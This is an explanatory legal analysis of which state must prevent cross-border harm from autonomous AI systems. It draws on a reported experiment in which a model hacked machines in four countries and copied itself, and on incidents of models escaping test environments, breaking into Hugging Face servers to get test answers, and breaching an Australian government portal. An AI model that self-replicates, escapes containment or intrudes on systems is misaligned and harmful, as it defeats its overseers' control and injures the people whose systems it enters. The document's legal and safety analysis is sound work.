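# Which state must prevent harm when an autonomous AI system runs across borders

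## What happens when an AI system runs in several countries?

International law requires every state to take reasonable care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not seriously harm other states. This duty of prevention is easiest to apply when one government rules both the place where the danger arises and the people who create it, as with a factory upstream of a border. An autonomous AI system, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one, may have no single location. A company can train the model in one country and run it on servers in a second, rented from a firm based in a third, and the system may leave working copies of itself in a fourth. Several governments then have some control over the system, and it is unclear which of them must act, or from what moment.

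### A test across four countries

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an experiment that closely resembles this situation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group rented four machines from three cloud firms, one machine each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on the Canadian machine and gave it a single written instruction. Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model, which means Alibaba has published its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run it.

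From then on nobody intervened. The model broke into the American machine, copied its weights there along with the software that lets it act as an agent, passed on the original instruction and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The researchers ended the chain there after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the last copy still able to attack further machines. Each copy had everything it needed, so switching off the Canadian machine halfway through would not have stopped the others.

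The four-country chain is a single demonstration, and Air and colleagues give no success rate for it. Their rates come from the main test, in which a model had to take over one machine and get a working copy running on it. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33%), excluding 11 runs in which it refused the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tried, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), also excluding refusals. But Claude did not copy itself. It installed the weights of a larger Qwen model because its own weights sit on servers it could not copy from, so the 81% measures its skill at breaking into a machine and setting up a model there.

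Longer chains were much less reliable. With the larger Qwen model, in a simulated network, the success rate was 19% at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the three steps are independent, about one try in a thousand would complete the whole chain. But a thousand tries is not many for software, and these models date from early 2026. Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the trend mattered most. Within about a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

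Palisade made the task easy on purpose. Each target had one simple weakness and none of a business's normal defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Few machines on the open internet have the chips to run such a model, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that are both reachable and weak. The test was also authorised, because the group attacked machines it had rented and prepared. A person gave the order, so the experiment measured whether a model can spread, not whether it would try to without being told. On the second question, the paper cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even though measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

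### Acting abroad and living abroad

An AI system can operate across borders in two ways that put very different demands on governments. In the first, an agent stays on its developer's servers and acts on other people's computers through the network, much as a human hacker works from home. In the second, copies with their own weights run on machines abroad and no longer need the developer.

AI agents have already acted on remote systems. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking skill, several of its models had escaped a closed environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. These were a real company's working systems, and the models got in partly through previously unknown flaws, so the weakness of Palisade's targets is less reassuring. OpenAI did not say where the servers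 were, so it is unclear whether the incident crossed a border. OpenAI also did not report that any model weights had left its own machines.

Similar reports followed within weeks. Anthropic's models compromised real systems outside a test because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute then said that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations during its tests, as Transformer reported in *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The clearest case of cross-border harm is an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal, which CNA covered in *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026).

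As of early December 2026, the only public evidence about copies running abroad on their own comes from tests, including Palisade's. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reported another prototype in June, built to help people prepare for such malware. The most recent evidence comes from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), looked at cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A small model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though in simplified tests. Zhou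 and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

If they are right, many more states might find copies on their territory. Palisade's copies needed a server with an expensive chip, which only a limited number of data centres have, whereas televisions are everywhere. The copies would spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but there would be no central point at which to stop the spread.

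In practice, the two situations differ in who can shut the system down. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part. The company could do that on its own authority, and one government could have ordered it to. If the copies are self-sufficient, someone has to disable every one, and each may be under a different government's authority.

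Some cases are hard to classify. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the models also used accounts on other online services, one as a relay and another to store data. Data or tools left on a foreign server cannot carry on the activity once the developer stops the agent, so leaving them there differs from leaving a copy of the model. Claude's runs in the Palisade test are harder to classify, because the agent stayed on its developer's side but left behind a working copy of another company's model. Had this happened between countries and without permission, it would have involved both an agent acting from its home state and a copy running abroad, with two developers in two home states.

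### The parts of a running system and the states they point to

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any specific jurisdiction. The Palisade chain suggests a somewhat different problem: the system had too many jurisdictions, because every copy sat on a physical machine in a country with a government. Chesterman's concern still applies when nobody knows where the machines are, and Palisade knew only because it had rented them.

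The parts of a running AI system can be linked to states in three ways: by territory (where something happens), jurisdiction (whom a state may lawfully regulate) and control (what a state can direct in practice).

| Part of the system | State it points to | What makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Home state, where the company has its legal seat or does its main work | Jurisdiction over the company, and usually territory as well |
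| Weights | The state where the file is stored; after publication, potentially any state | Territory, and control for as long as few people hold the file |
| Server | Host state, if an owner or paying customer runs the system there; otherwise a state where copies run | Territory |
| Cloud company | Provider state, the company's home | Jurisdiction over the company, which may be able to switch off machines in other countries |
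| User who gives the instruction | The state where the user is, and often the user's state of nationality | Territory or jurisdiction |
| Network (cables, relays, borrowed accounts) | The states that the traffic passes through | Territory, but often for seconds and without anyone there knowing |

The table has no row for the affected state, the one that suffers the harm, because no part of the system has to be located there. The affected state may also be one of the states listed.

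One country can fill several rows. If a large American developer runs its model in its own American data centre, the United States is the home state, host state and provider state, and there is little doubt about which state must act. Once companies rent machines, different countries can easily fill these rows. In the Palisade test, one cloud firm supplied both the American and the Finnish machine, so at least one of them was outside the firm's home country.

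Model weights are the least stable link between an AI system and a particular state. They tie the system to a few buildings and a few people while the developer keeps them secret, but not once they are published. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded a fresh copy of the weights from a public website instead of copying the file from machine to machine, though the researchers had not suggested it.

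### What the law asks of a state

The duty of prevention requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities linked to it from causing serious harm to other states. A state that takes those steps meets the duty even if the harm still occurs. For AI, most of the difficulty lies in deciding what kind of link is required and how strong it must be.

Lawyers judge those steps by a standard of care called due diligence, which is an obligation of effort. A government that requires developers to secure their models, checks that they do so and reacts quickly when something goes wrong may have met the standard even if an agent gets out and does damage abroad. A government that had the same warnings and did nothing has probably failed it. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists six factors that raise or lower the standard: the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity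 to take measures, its control over the source, the degree of risk, the severity of the possible harm, and any vulnerability or special quality of those whom the duty protects. Two states can therefore owe the same duty over the same system but have to take quite different measures.

Attribution is a separate idea. It means treating conduct as the state's own act, as when a soldier or a ministry official does something on duty. A private company's conduct is not normally attributed to its government. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the break-in is not automatically an act of the United States, but the United States may still be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable care over what the company was doing. Besson therefore treats responsibility for negligence separately from responsibility for the acts of private persons.

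This separation is helpful for autonomous systems. It is hard to decide whose act it is when a model does something nobody told it to do, and the duty of prevention does not require an answer. Some cases still raise both ideas. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so if an agent being tested there harms people in another country, someone could argue that the United Kingdom itself acted.

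A state breaches the duty only if it knew or should have known of the danger. It is not enough that something harmful happened on its territory. In the simple case, the state actually knows, because a foreign government has sent it the address of a server and said what is running on it. A state should have known if it received clear signs of the danger and did not look into them. This standard stops states from benefiting from ignoring such signs, but it does not require them to monitor every computer in the country.

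It is hard to say how much a government should have known about a copy. Air and colleagues point out that a spreading agent leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual use of chips, but that ordinary AI businesses produce the same traces every day. In their test, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company needs 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 estimate they cite. A government may therefore know for months that such copying is possible before it learns that a copy is running at a particular address. That general knowledge can be reason enough to regulate developers and data centres, but it is a weak basis for blaming a state over one server that nobody had reported.

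The last distinction is between the power to regulate and the power to enforce. A state may make rules for its own companies' conduct abroad, but its officers may not enforce those rules in another country, in person or by remote access, without that country's consent or some other legal ground. Suppose an unauthorised copy is running in country B, in a data centre that belongs to a company from country A. A can order the company to shut the machine down and can fine it at home if it refuses. Without either B's consent or another legal ground, A's police may not enter the building, and A's cyber unit may not log in remotely and delete the copy. B can do all of these things if it knows about the copy and has people able to deal with it.

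Due diligence never requires a state to do what the law forbids, so these limits on enforcement also limit the duty. If the machine belongs instead to a private person in B who has no tie to A, A has nobody to give orders to, and its remaining duty is to warn B and ask it to act.

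## Which rules require prevention, and what ties each to a particular state?

No treaty specifies which state must stop an autonomous AI system from doing harm abroad. Lawyers have to work from older rules, which courts and governments developed for sea mines, factory smoke and mass killing. Four of these rules could apply, and they differ mainly in what ties a state to the danger. Different states can therefore be responsible for the same system under different rules.

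| Rule | What ties the duty to a state | Does it cover harm done by software? | State that would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel rule | Control of the territory used, plus knowledge | Yes, if the harm violates another state's rights | Host state, and any state where copies run |
| No-harm rule | Territory, jurisdiction or control over a risky activity | Physical harm at most under the 2001 articles; perhaps more under customary law | Host state or state where copies run; possibly also the home state or provider state |
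| Human rights law | Jurisdiction over the victims or, for some bodies, control over the harmful activity | Yes, if it endangers a protected right such as life | The state that controls the activity, or only the victims' own state, depending on the court |
| Duty to prevent genocide | Capacity to influence the perpetrators | Only as part of a genocide | Any state with real influence |

Customary law is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. The Corfu Channel rule and the no-harm rule are both customary, so they can apply to AI even though no treaty assigns the duty to a particular state.

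### Corfu Channel: territory and knowledge

A state must not knowingly let others use its territory in ways that violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, stated this rule in a case the United Kingdom brought against Albania. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 45 officers and sailors died. The judges never established who laid the mines. According to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), an extract from an institute at New York University, they rejected the idea that Albania had laid them, since it had only a few launches and motor boats, and they found no proof that it had colluded with Yugoslavia. They still ruled against Albania, by 11 votes to 5, because they concluded that it must have known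 of the minefield and it had warned nobody.

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice tied Albania to the explosions through its control of territory and its knowledge of the mines. The headnote lists "control of territory as ground for responsibility", but the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible, so the judges looked for signs that it had known about them. Albania kept a close watch on those waters, and an ordinary lookout on the coast would have seen the mines being laid.

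UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws from the judgment a further condition that there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce the harm. Albania had that possibility because about two hours passed between the first sighting of the British ships and the first explosion, long enough to send a warning.

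This rule is not limited to explosions or pollution. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, apply it directly to AI. In their view, a state must take the necessary steps against acts that it knows, or should know, come from its territory and violate another state's rights, even if private persons commit them. One of their examples, which involves no physical damage, is the use of recommendation algorithms to spread false information about elections. They say this has undermined the target states' right to be free from foreign intervention.

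The condition that the act must violate a state's rights is harder to apply to an AI agent. When an agent breaks into a government portal, as happened in Australia, the affected state can plausibly claim that it was itself injured. If the agent steals data from a private company, it is less clear which of the state's rights the theft violates. One possible test is whether the act would have been unlawful if a foreign government had done it. This test would cover sabotage of a power grid and probably exclude much ordinary cybercrime, but states have not agreed on it. Penelope Ridings (2025), who leads the International Law Commission's current work on due diligence, listed which rights trigger the duty among the unresolved problems in a presentation to European governments' legal advisers.

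The Corfu Channel rule ties the duty to territory, so it falls on the states where the machines are. The host state owes the duty while a customer runs the system there, and a state where copies run owes it once it knows or should know of them. The duty of the developer's home state is less certain. Its territory is plainly in use while an agent works from the developer's own servers there, but once a copy runs on its own in another country, the harm can continue without anything on the home state's territory.

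A much older case suggests that a home state might still be responsible for harm abroad caused by something it allowed to leave. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which took on its guns after leaving Britain and then raided American merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal held Britain liable for failing to use due diligence to stop the ship. The case shows that the relevant moment can be the departure instead of the later attack, since Britain's failure happened in a British port even though the damage happened far away. It is only an analogy for a developer that lets a model escape, because the tribunal was applying special rules for neutral states that Britain and the United States had agreed on in a treaty the year before.

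### The no-harm rule: jurisdiction or control

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes into the American state of Washington. The arbitral tribunal in the *Trail Smelter* case found in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes significant injury in another state. The most detailed statement of the resulting rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that writes down existing international law and proposes how to develop it. Article 3, the central provision, requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles never became a treaty, but Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in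 *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, regard Article 3 as a statement of customary law.

The duty starts earlier than under Corfu Channel. It covers lawful activities, such as training or selling a model, and applies when a government decides whether and how to allow them. It depends on the risk that a properly informed observer would have seen, so a state can be bound without knowing that someone is misusing a particular server. The Commission counted both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of significant harm as such a risk. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious or substantial.

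An activity can also become risky after it has begun. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous because of an earthquake, and added that new scientific knowledge can have the same effect. The duty to prevent harm could therefore apply to an AI service that looked harmless at launch, once tests showed that the model could spread by itself.

The 2001 articles place the duty on the "state of origin", which they define as the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity is planned or carried out. This wording could cover almost every state in the chain, but the commentary treats territory as the dominant link. If several states have competing claims to jurisdiction over an activity, the claim based on territory prevails, although the Commission also said that states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply. An exception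 applies where a state has to accept limits on its authority. If a foreign ship is merely passing through a state's coastal waters, for instance, the state whose flag it flies must take the preventive measures.

The word "planned" more likely refers to an activity that has not started yet, such as a chemical plant awaiting its licence, because the articles deal with authorising and regulating hazardous projects. Less plausibly, it could cover the developer's home state, where engineers design a system that customers later run elsewhere. A home state that wanted to avoid the duty would rely on the Commission's explanation of "state of origin", which omits "planned" and refers only to the place where activities "are carried out".

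"Jurisdiction" is a better basis for placing the duty on the home state. The Commission used the word for activities that international law authorises a state to regulate, even outside its territory, and states may regulate their own companies' conduct abroad. On a literal reading, a developer's home state and a cloud company's home state could both be states of origin for a system that runs in a third country. But the commentary gives narrower examples, which concern ships, the high seas and outer space, where no other state has territory. The Commission did not discuss a company that rents machines in a country with its own functioning government, and it expressly declined to settle all conflicts of jurisdiction.

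In the 2001 articles, "control" applies only when a state governs a place without legal title, for instance after an occupation or an unlawful annexation. It does not refer to the power to switch a system off. The Commission took the idea from the ICJ's 1971 *Namibia* opinion. South Africa was still administering Namibia after the UN had ended its right to do so, and the judges held that it remained answerable to other states for how it used its powers there, because this depended on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title."

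Under *Namibia*, a state that occupies a region where copies of an AI system run in a data centre cannot avoid the duty to prevent harm by saying that the land is not legally its own. But *Namibia* concerned control over territory, so it gives little support to the argument that a government controls a foreign server because a company at home holds the administrator's password.

### Does harm done by software count as physical?

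Article 1 of the 2001 articles could exclude most AI incidents, because it limits the articles to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission explained that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the explosives blow up by accident, which comes from what they are made of, but not the possibility that someone uses them in a war, which does not follow from having them.

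A file of weights resembles the first half of that illustration, because nothing in it can explode and the danger comes from what someone, or the model itself, does with it. Running the model has physical effects, since chips draw power and give off heat, but the harm to people in another country comes from the commands the system sends.

Some cases might still be covered because of what those commands do. Suppose an agent takes over the controls of a foreign dam and opens the gates. The flood is as physical as the fumes from Trail, and it would be odd if a state had to prevent the fumes but could ignore the flood. A strict reader could reply that the flood results from the meaning of the commands and not from any physical quality of the computing. The case for covering theft of money or data is weaker, because there may be no physical effect at any point. An attack that encrypts a hospital's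 records falls between the dam and the theft, since nothing breaks but patients may die.

There are good reasons not to treat this limit as part of customary law everywhere. The Commission said it introduced the requirement to keep its project manageable and to leave out harm caused by monetary, social and economic policy. It did not decide that states may let computers in their territory damage their neighbours. Coco and de Souza Dias describe the underlying duty as protecting persons, property and the environment, and apply it to cyber harm. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, reported that several states argued in the recent ICJ proceedings on climate change for a due diligence duty that goes beyond environmental harm and has no minimum threshold.

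Those arguments are not yet settled law. The no-harm rule is therefore a reasonable basis for a duty to prevent an AI system from causing physical damage abroad, but a doubtful one when only data or money is lost. For those losses, the Corfu Channel rule is the safer basis, provided the affected state can identify a right that was violated.

### Human rights law: control over the harmful activity

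Unlike the first two rules, which protect states from one another, human rights treaties protect people. A state normally has obligations under these treaties only to people within its "jurisdiction", which usually means people on its territory. If an AI system operating from one country harms a person in another, that person would therefore have to show that the foreign state had jurisdiction over them.

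In its Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 of 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that people harmed across a border fall under the jurisdiction of the state of origin if that state has effective control over the activities that caused the harm. The court reasoned that the state that controls the activity is the one that can prevent the damage. The opinion responded to a request from Colombia about environmental damage in the Caribbean.

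The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took up this test in *Sacchi* in 2021. Sixteen children had complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee accepted that the five states could have jurisdiction over children living elsewhere, because those states controlled the sources of the emissions and could foresee the harm. It then dismissed the complaints because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

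This test fits AI fairly well because it depends on who can govern the activity and does not require physical consequences. A home state that can order its developer to stop an agent has strong control over that agent, wherever the victims live. It has much less control over a copy that has moved to a stranger's computer abroad. As copies spread, responsibility under this test would tend to shift from the home state or host state towards the state where the copies run.

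In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to follow this approach in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate change case that six young people from Portugal brought against Portugal and 32 other states. The applicants argued that the other states controlled emissions that affected their lives. The court held that jurisdiction under the European Convention depends on control over territory or people, and that control over a source of harm is not enough. The judges feared that the applicants' theory would give states obligations towards people almost anywhere in the world. They also noted that OC-23/17 and *Sacchi* used a concept of jurisdiction that the court's own case law did not recognise.

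A lawyer could try to distinguish an AI case from *Duarte Agostinho*. Greenhouse gases come from everywhere and mix, whereas investigators may be able to trace an intrusion to one server. This difference at least partly answers the worry about unlimited liability, but not the Court's main point that the relevant control is over people or places. Under the European approach, the victims' own state would be the one most clearly responsible to them. It must take reasonable steps to protect them but may have no power over the source of the harm.

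The decisions also differ in legal force and reach. OC-23/17 is an advisory opinion and the Committee's decisions on complaints are not binding judgments, while *Duarte Agostinho* is a ruling by the Grand Chamber, the European Court's most senior formation. The broadest reading of human rights jurisdiction would matter a great deal for the United States, home of several leading AI developers, but it is hardest to use there because the country has ratified neither the American Convention on Human Rights nor the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

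Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about how likely this is, so they rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law. States must already take active steps to protect life, and they conclude that this obligation, combined with the precautionary principle, requires states to regulate AI before anyone has proved the danger.

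The argument is most open to challenge where it relies on the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours remain in dispute, and a state that regards it as a policy guideline will not accept a binding duty based on it. The right to life is a much firmer basis, but a duty to do something about a possible catastrophe doesn't settle what a government must do about an agent that is breaking into foreign companies without threatening anyone's life.

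The argument from extinction avoids the disagreement between the Inter-American and European courts over jurisdiction. Extinction threatens everyone, including people in the developer's home state, and that state would owe them protection under any view of jurisdiction. The argument becomes weaker as the harm becomes more local. If an American company's system endangers only people in Peru, the United States has no duty to its own residents to prevent that harm, and whether it owes protection to people in Peru depends on which view of jurisdiction applies. The argument also implies that every state has this duty at once, and it provides no way to decide which of them should act first on a particular server.

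### The duty to prevent genocide: capacity to influence

The most demanding of the four rules comes from the ICJ's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. Bosnia had accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. The judges held that the 1995 Srebrenica massacre was genocide. They did not attribute it to Serbia, but they found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces money and military support, had reason to fear what they would do, and had not shown that it tried to stop them.

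The judges tied the duty to prevent genocide to a state's capacity to influence the people who are committing it or are likely to. That capacity depends on how far away the state is, how strong its political and other links with those people are, and what the law allows it to do. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It applies whether or not the killing happens on the state's own territory.

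If the same test applied to AI, it would single out states that the other rules treat as secondary. The developer's home state can give orders to the company that knows the model best. The provider state may be able to make one firm switch off machines in many countries. Even a country that exports the necessary chips would have some influence. A host state with a small police force and no technical staff might have less influence than any of them, although the server is in its territory.

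The judgment itself weighs against this reading, because the ICJ said that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention and did not intend to establish general case law for every obligation to prevent something. Other treaties are worded differently, and some contain a territorial limit. The Convention against Torture, for example, requires each state to prevent torture in territory under its jurisdiction. If influence alone created a duty to prevent harms other than genocide, the most powerful states would have to answer for a great many harms around the world, and they would have a ready justification for interfering in other countries.

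Supporters of a wider duty can point out that capacity already matters under the other rules, but it does not follow that a state owes a duty over every AI system it could stop. Capacity is one of Besson's six factors, and Coco and Dias cite the duty to prevent genocide as one of several that use a standard of due diligence. Under *Corfu Channel*, however, territory creates the duty, and capacity affects how much a state must do. Capacity helps decide whether a state owes anything at all in the *Bosnia* judgment, but for now that test applies to an AI system only if people use it to commit genocide.

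### Do these rules bind states online?

The UN negotiations on cyber security have treated prevention mainly as voluntary. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a list of norms for responsible behaviour. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technologies. The wording is close to the legal rule in Corfu Channel, but the experts described their norms as voluntary and non-binding.

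According to UNIDIR, a second group of experts explained in 2021 that the norm covers states that are aware of wrongful activity or have received notice of it in good faith. These states should take reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but they need not monitor everything on their networks. Awareness and notice are narrower than the "should have known" standard that Coco and Dias use. The difference matters for AI copies because a government may have good reason to suspect they are present before anybody reports a specific machine.

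The 2021 wording is also weak on autonomous systems because it refers to wrongful acts by another state or by a "non-State actor", such as a criminal group. A copy that keeps running with no person directing it is not clearly either of these, so a reluctant government could argue that nobody was committing a wrongful act on its territory. Coco and de Souza Dias avoid the problem by describing due diligence as covering harm regardless of "who or what" caused it, which makes more sense for a duty that does not depend on attribution. Governments have not adopted that wording in norm 13(c).

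The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, went further than the UN and concluded that a binding rule already exists. Its Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence over its territory and over cyber infrastructure "under its governmental control" if operations from there affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences. A state's military server abroad would be under its governmental control, but a commercial data centre abroad generally would not, even if a company from that state owns it. The *Manual* therefore supports a duty on host states but offers little support for one on provider states. Governments are also not bound to follow the *Manual*.

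Governments disagree about the status of due diligence online. Coco and Dias record that Finland, France and the Netherlands have referred to it as both a principle and an obligation. Costa Rica said it is binding in a national position published in 2023. The European Union listed due diligence among the fundamental principles and rules of international law that apply in cyberspace at the first substantive session of the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security.

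According to Coco and de Souza Dias, at least four other states have expressed scepticism: Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation of due diligence. The US position is significant for AI because so many developers and cloud companies are American.

The number of published positions is weak evidence of which side is winning. According to the European Union, more than 100 states have set out their views on how international law applies online, individually or collectively. Much of that total comes from two common positions, one by the EU, which has 27 members, and one by the African Union, which has 55. A state that publishes a position also does not necessarily accept every rule in it as binding.

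States still disagreed about due diligence when a five-year UN working group held its closing talks. According to a session summary by Digital Watch, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the text did not adequately reflect the discussion of due diligence and other legal questions. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) frames the controversy as whether due diligence is a general legal rule or only behaviour that other states expect.

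Coco and de Souza Dias think nobody needs to prove a special "cyber due diligence" rule, because international law applies to new technology by default unless states agree on an exception. The Corfu Channel rule, the no-harm rule, human rights law and the law of armed conflict already require care in their own fields. They call the result a patchwork. States keep these obligations even if they disagree about the label.

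Their critics reply that custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and that scholars should not present a rule they want as one that already exists. Few governments have acted in cyberspace as if the law required them to prevent harm. States also called norm 13(c) voluntary, which suggests they did not think they were restating the law.

Jensen and Watts, two American scholars whom Coco and de Souza Dias discuss, see advantages in a binding duty to prevent harm but also warn of its drawbacks, and they ask in their article's title whether it would be a "crude destabilizer". If a state breaches such a duty, the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A state could then face retaliation for failing to police servers, even though it had attacked nobody.

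Coco and de Souza Dias have the better argument on the main point. The ICJ described the Corfu Channel obligation as belonging to every state and tied it to territory, and a server stands on territory just as a harbour does. Those who say that no special cyber rule has developed may be right, but that would not show that the general rule excludes data centres. The United States raises a more serious objection because it disputes a general duty of due diligence, not only a cyber version.

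The critics have a stronger argument about what the general rule requires. Even if the rule applies, how much a state must know and how serious the harm must be remain unsettled. A claim would therefore be strongest against a state that let a copy of the system run for weeks after it was reported.

### The International Law Commission's current work

In 2025, the Commission that wrote the 2001 articles added "due diligence in international law" to its programme as a separate topic. It appointed Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports for debate. The topic extends beyond environmental harm, the focus of much of the earlier work, and may include cyberspace. The Commission's work could eventually settle some of the disagreement among governments.

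Ridings describes two competing ideas of due diligence. The first treats it as an obligation in itself, as in Corfu Channel. The second treats it as the standard for judging whether a state has met a separate obligation, such as the duty to prevent pollution. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026), Ridings observed that scholars had moved from the first idea to the second over recent decades, but in her 2025 presentation she said that the first had revived in states' positions on cyberspace.

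If due diligence is only a standard, a lawyer dealing with harm from an AI system must first find another rule that applies to the harm and to the state. If it is an obligation in itself, the Corfu Channel test may be enough. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ called the standard stringent, but it was dealing with environmental harm and did not decide whether due diligence in general is a standard or an obligation.

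Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the history of due diligence and sets out questions for later work. The Commission was debating it in July. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, praised it as a survey and asked for the second report to be more prescriptive. He also raised the central question for cross-border AI, whether due diligence concerns territory and relations between neighbours or is a broader expectation about how states behave. He said that a strictly territorial idea may fit badly with cyberspace and that the first report had left the question largely untouched. If the Commission chose the broader idea, home states and provider states would find it harder to argue that the duty belongs only to the country with the server.

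He also called for closer study of what a state ought to have known. In his view, the law can expect states to know more as technology improves. That would make it harder for a government to claim ignorance if it has good monitoring tools but chooses not to look at the results. But he also wanted the Commission to consider each state's abilities and the help that weaker states may need from others.

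Nothing binding is likely to come out of this soon. In late May 2026 the International Law Commission's guide to the topic listed no text from the Commission's drafting committee and no comments from governments, and it listed the outcome as work in progress. The Commission issued its annual report in September, and the General Assembly's legal committee debated the Commission's reports from 26 to 28 October, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Nominations have opened for an election of the Commission's members in 2027, so some of the people who choose between the territorial and the broader idea may not yet be in office. The 2001 articles grew out of a topic that the Commission took up in 1978.

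## What does the developer's home state owe?

The developer's home state can act earlier than any other government. It can require a company to test a model before release, set security rules for the weights, or bar it from giving an unfinished agent access to the live internet. A single order to the company at that stage can prevent every later copy, whereas once the copies in a chain like Palisade's are running, four governments each have to find a machine and switch it off.

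Two legal arguments turn this practical advantage into a duty. The first relies on a broad reading of "planned" in the Commission's definition of the state of origin, under which designing and training a model would count as planning what it later does. The second applies however "planned" is read, because training and testing are activities in their own right. A company that tests an unfinished agent on the open internet is already doing something risky in its home state.

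The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, took a similar view in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. It said international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, and that the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse. It also saw a difficulty, because a state usually answers only for harm it could foresee and an agent may do something nobody expected. This difficulty seems overstated for intrusions, because a government does not have to predict which website an agent will break into if it has good reason to think such agents break into websites.

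The home state's duty is much easier to defend if the developer also runs the system. Alibaba made Qwen, the model in Palisade's chain, but it did not start the chain. China could have required Alibaba to test for self-replication before publishing the weights, but it could do very little afterward. The Commission can hardly have meant "planned" to cover everything that people later do with a model, because China would then be a state of origin for every misuse of Qwen anywhere in the world.

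Other governments can regulate a developer too. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggested that the law could apply to any company whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. But they warned against extending domestic power too far, and wanted the UK to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible. An affected state that regulates a foreign developer will often need the developer's home state to inspect laboratories or collect fines.

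### Which state is the developer's home?

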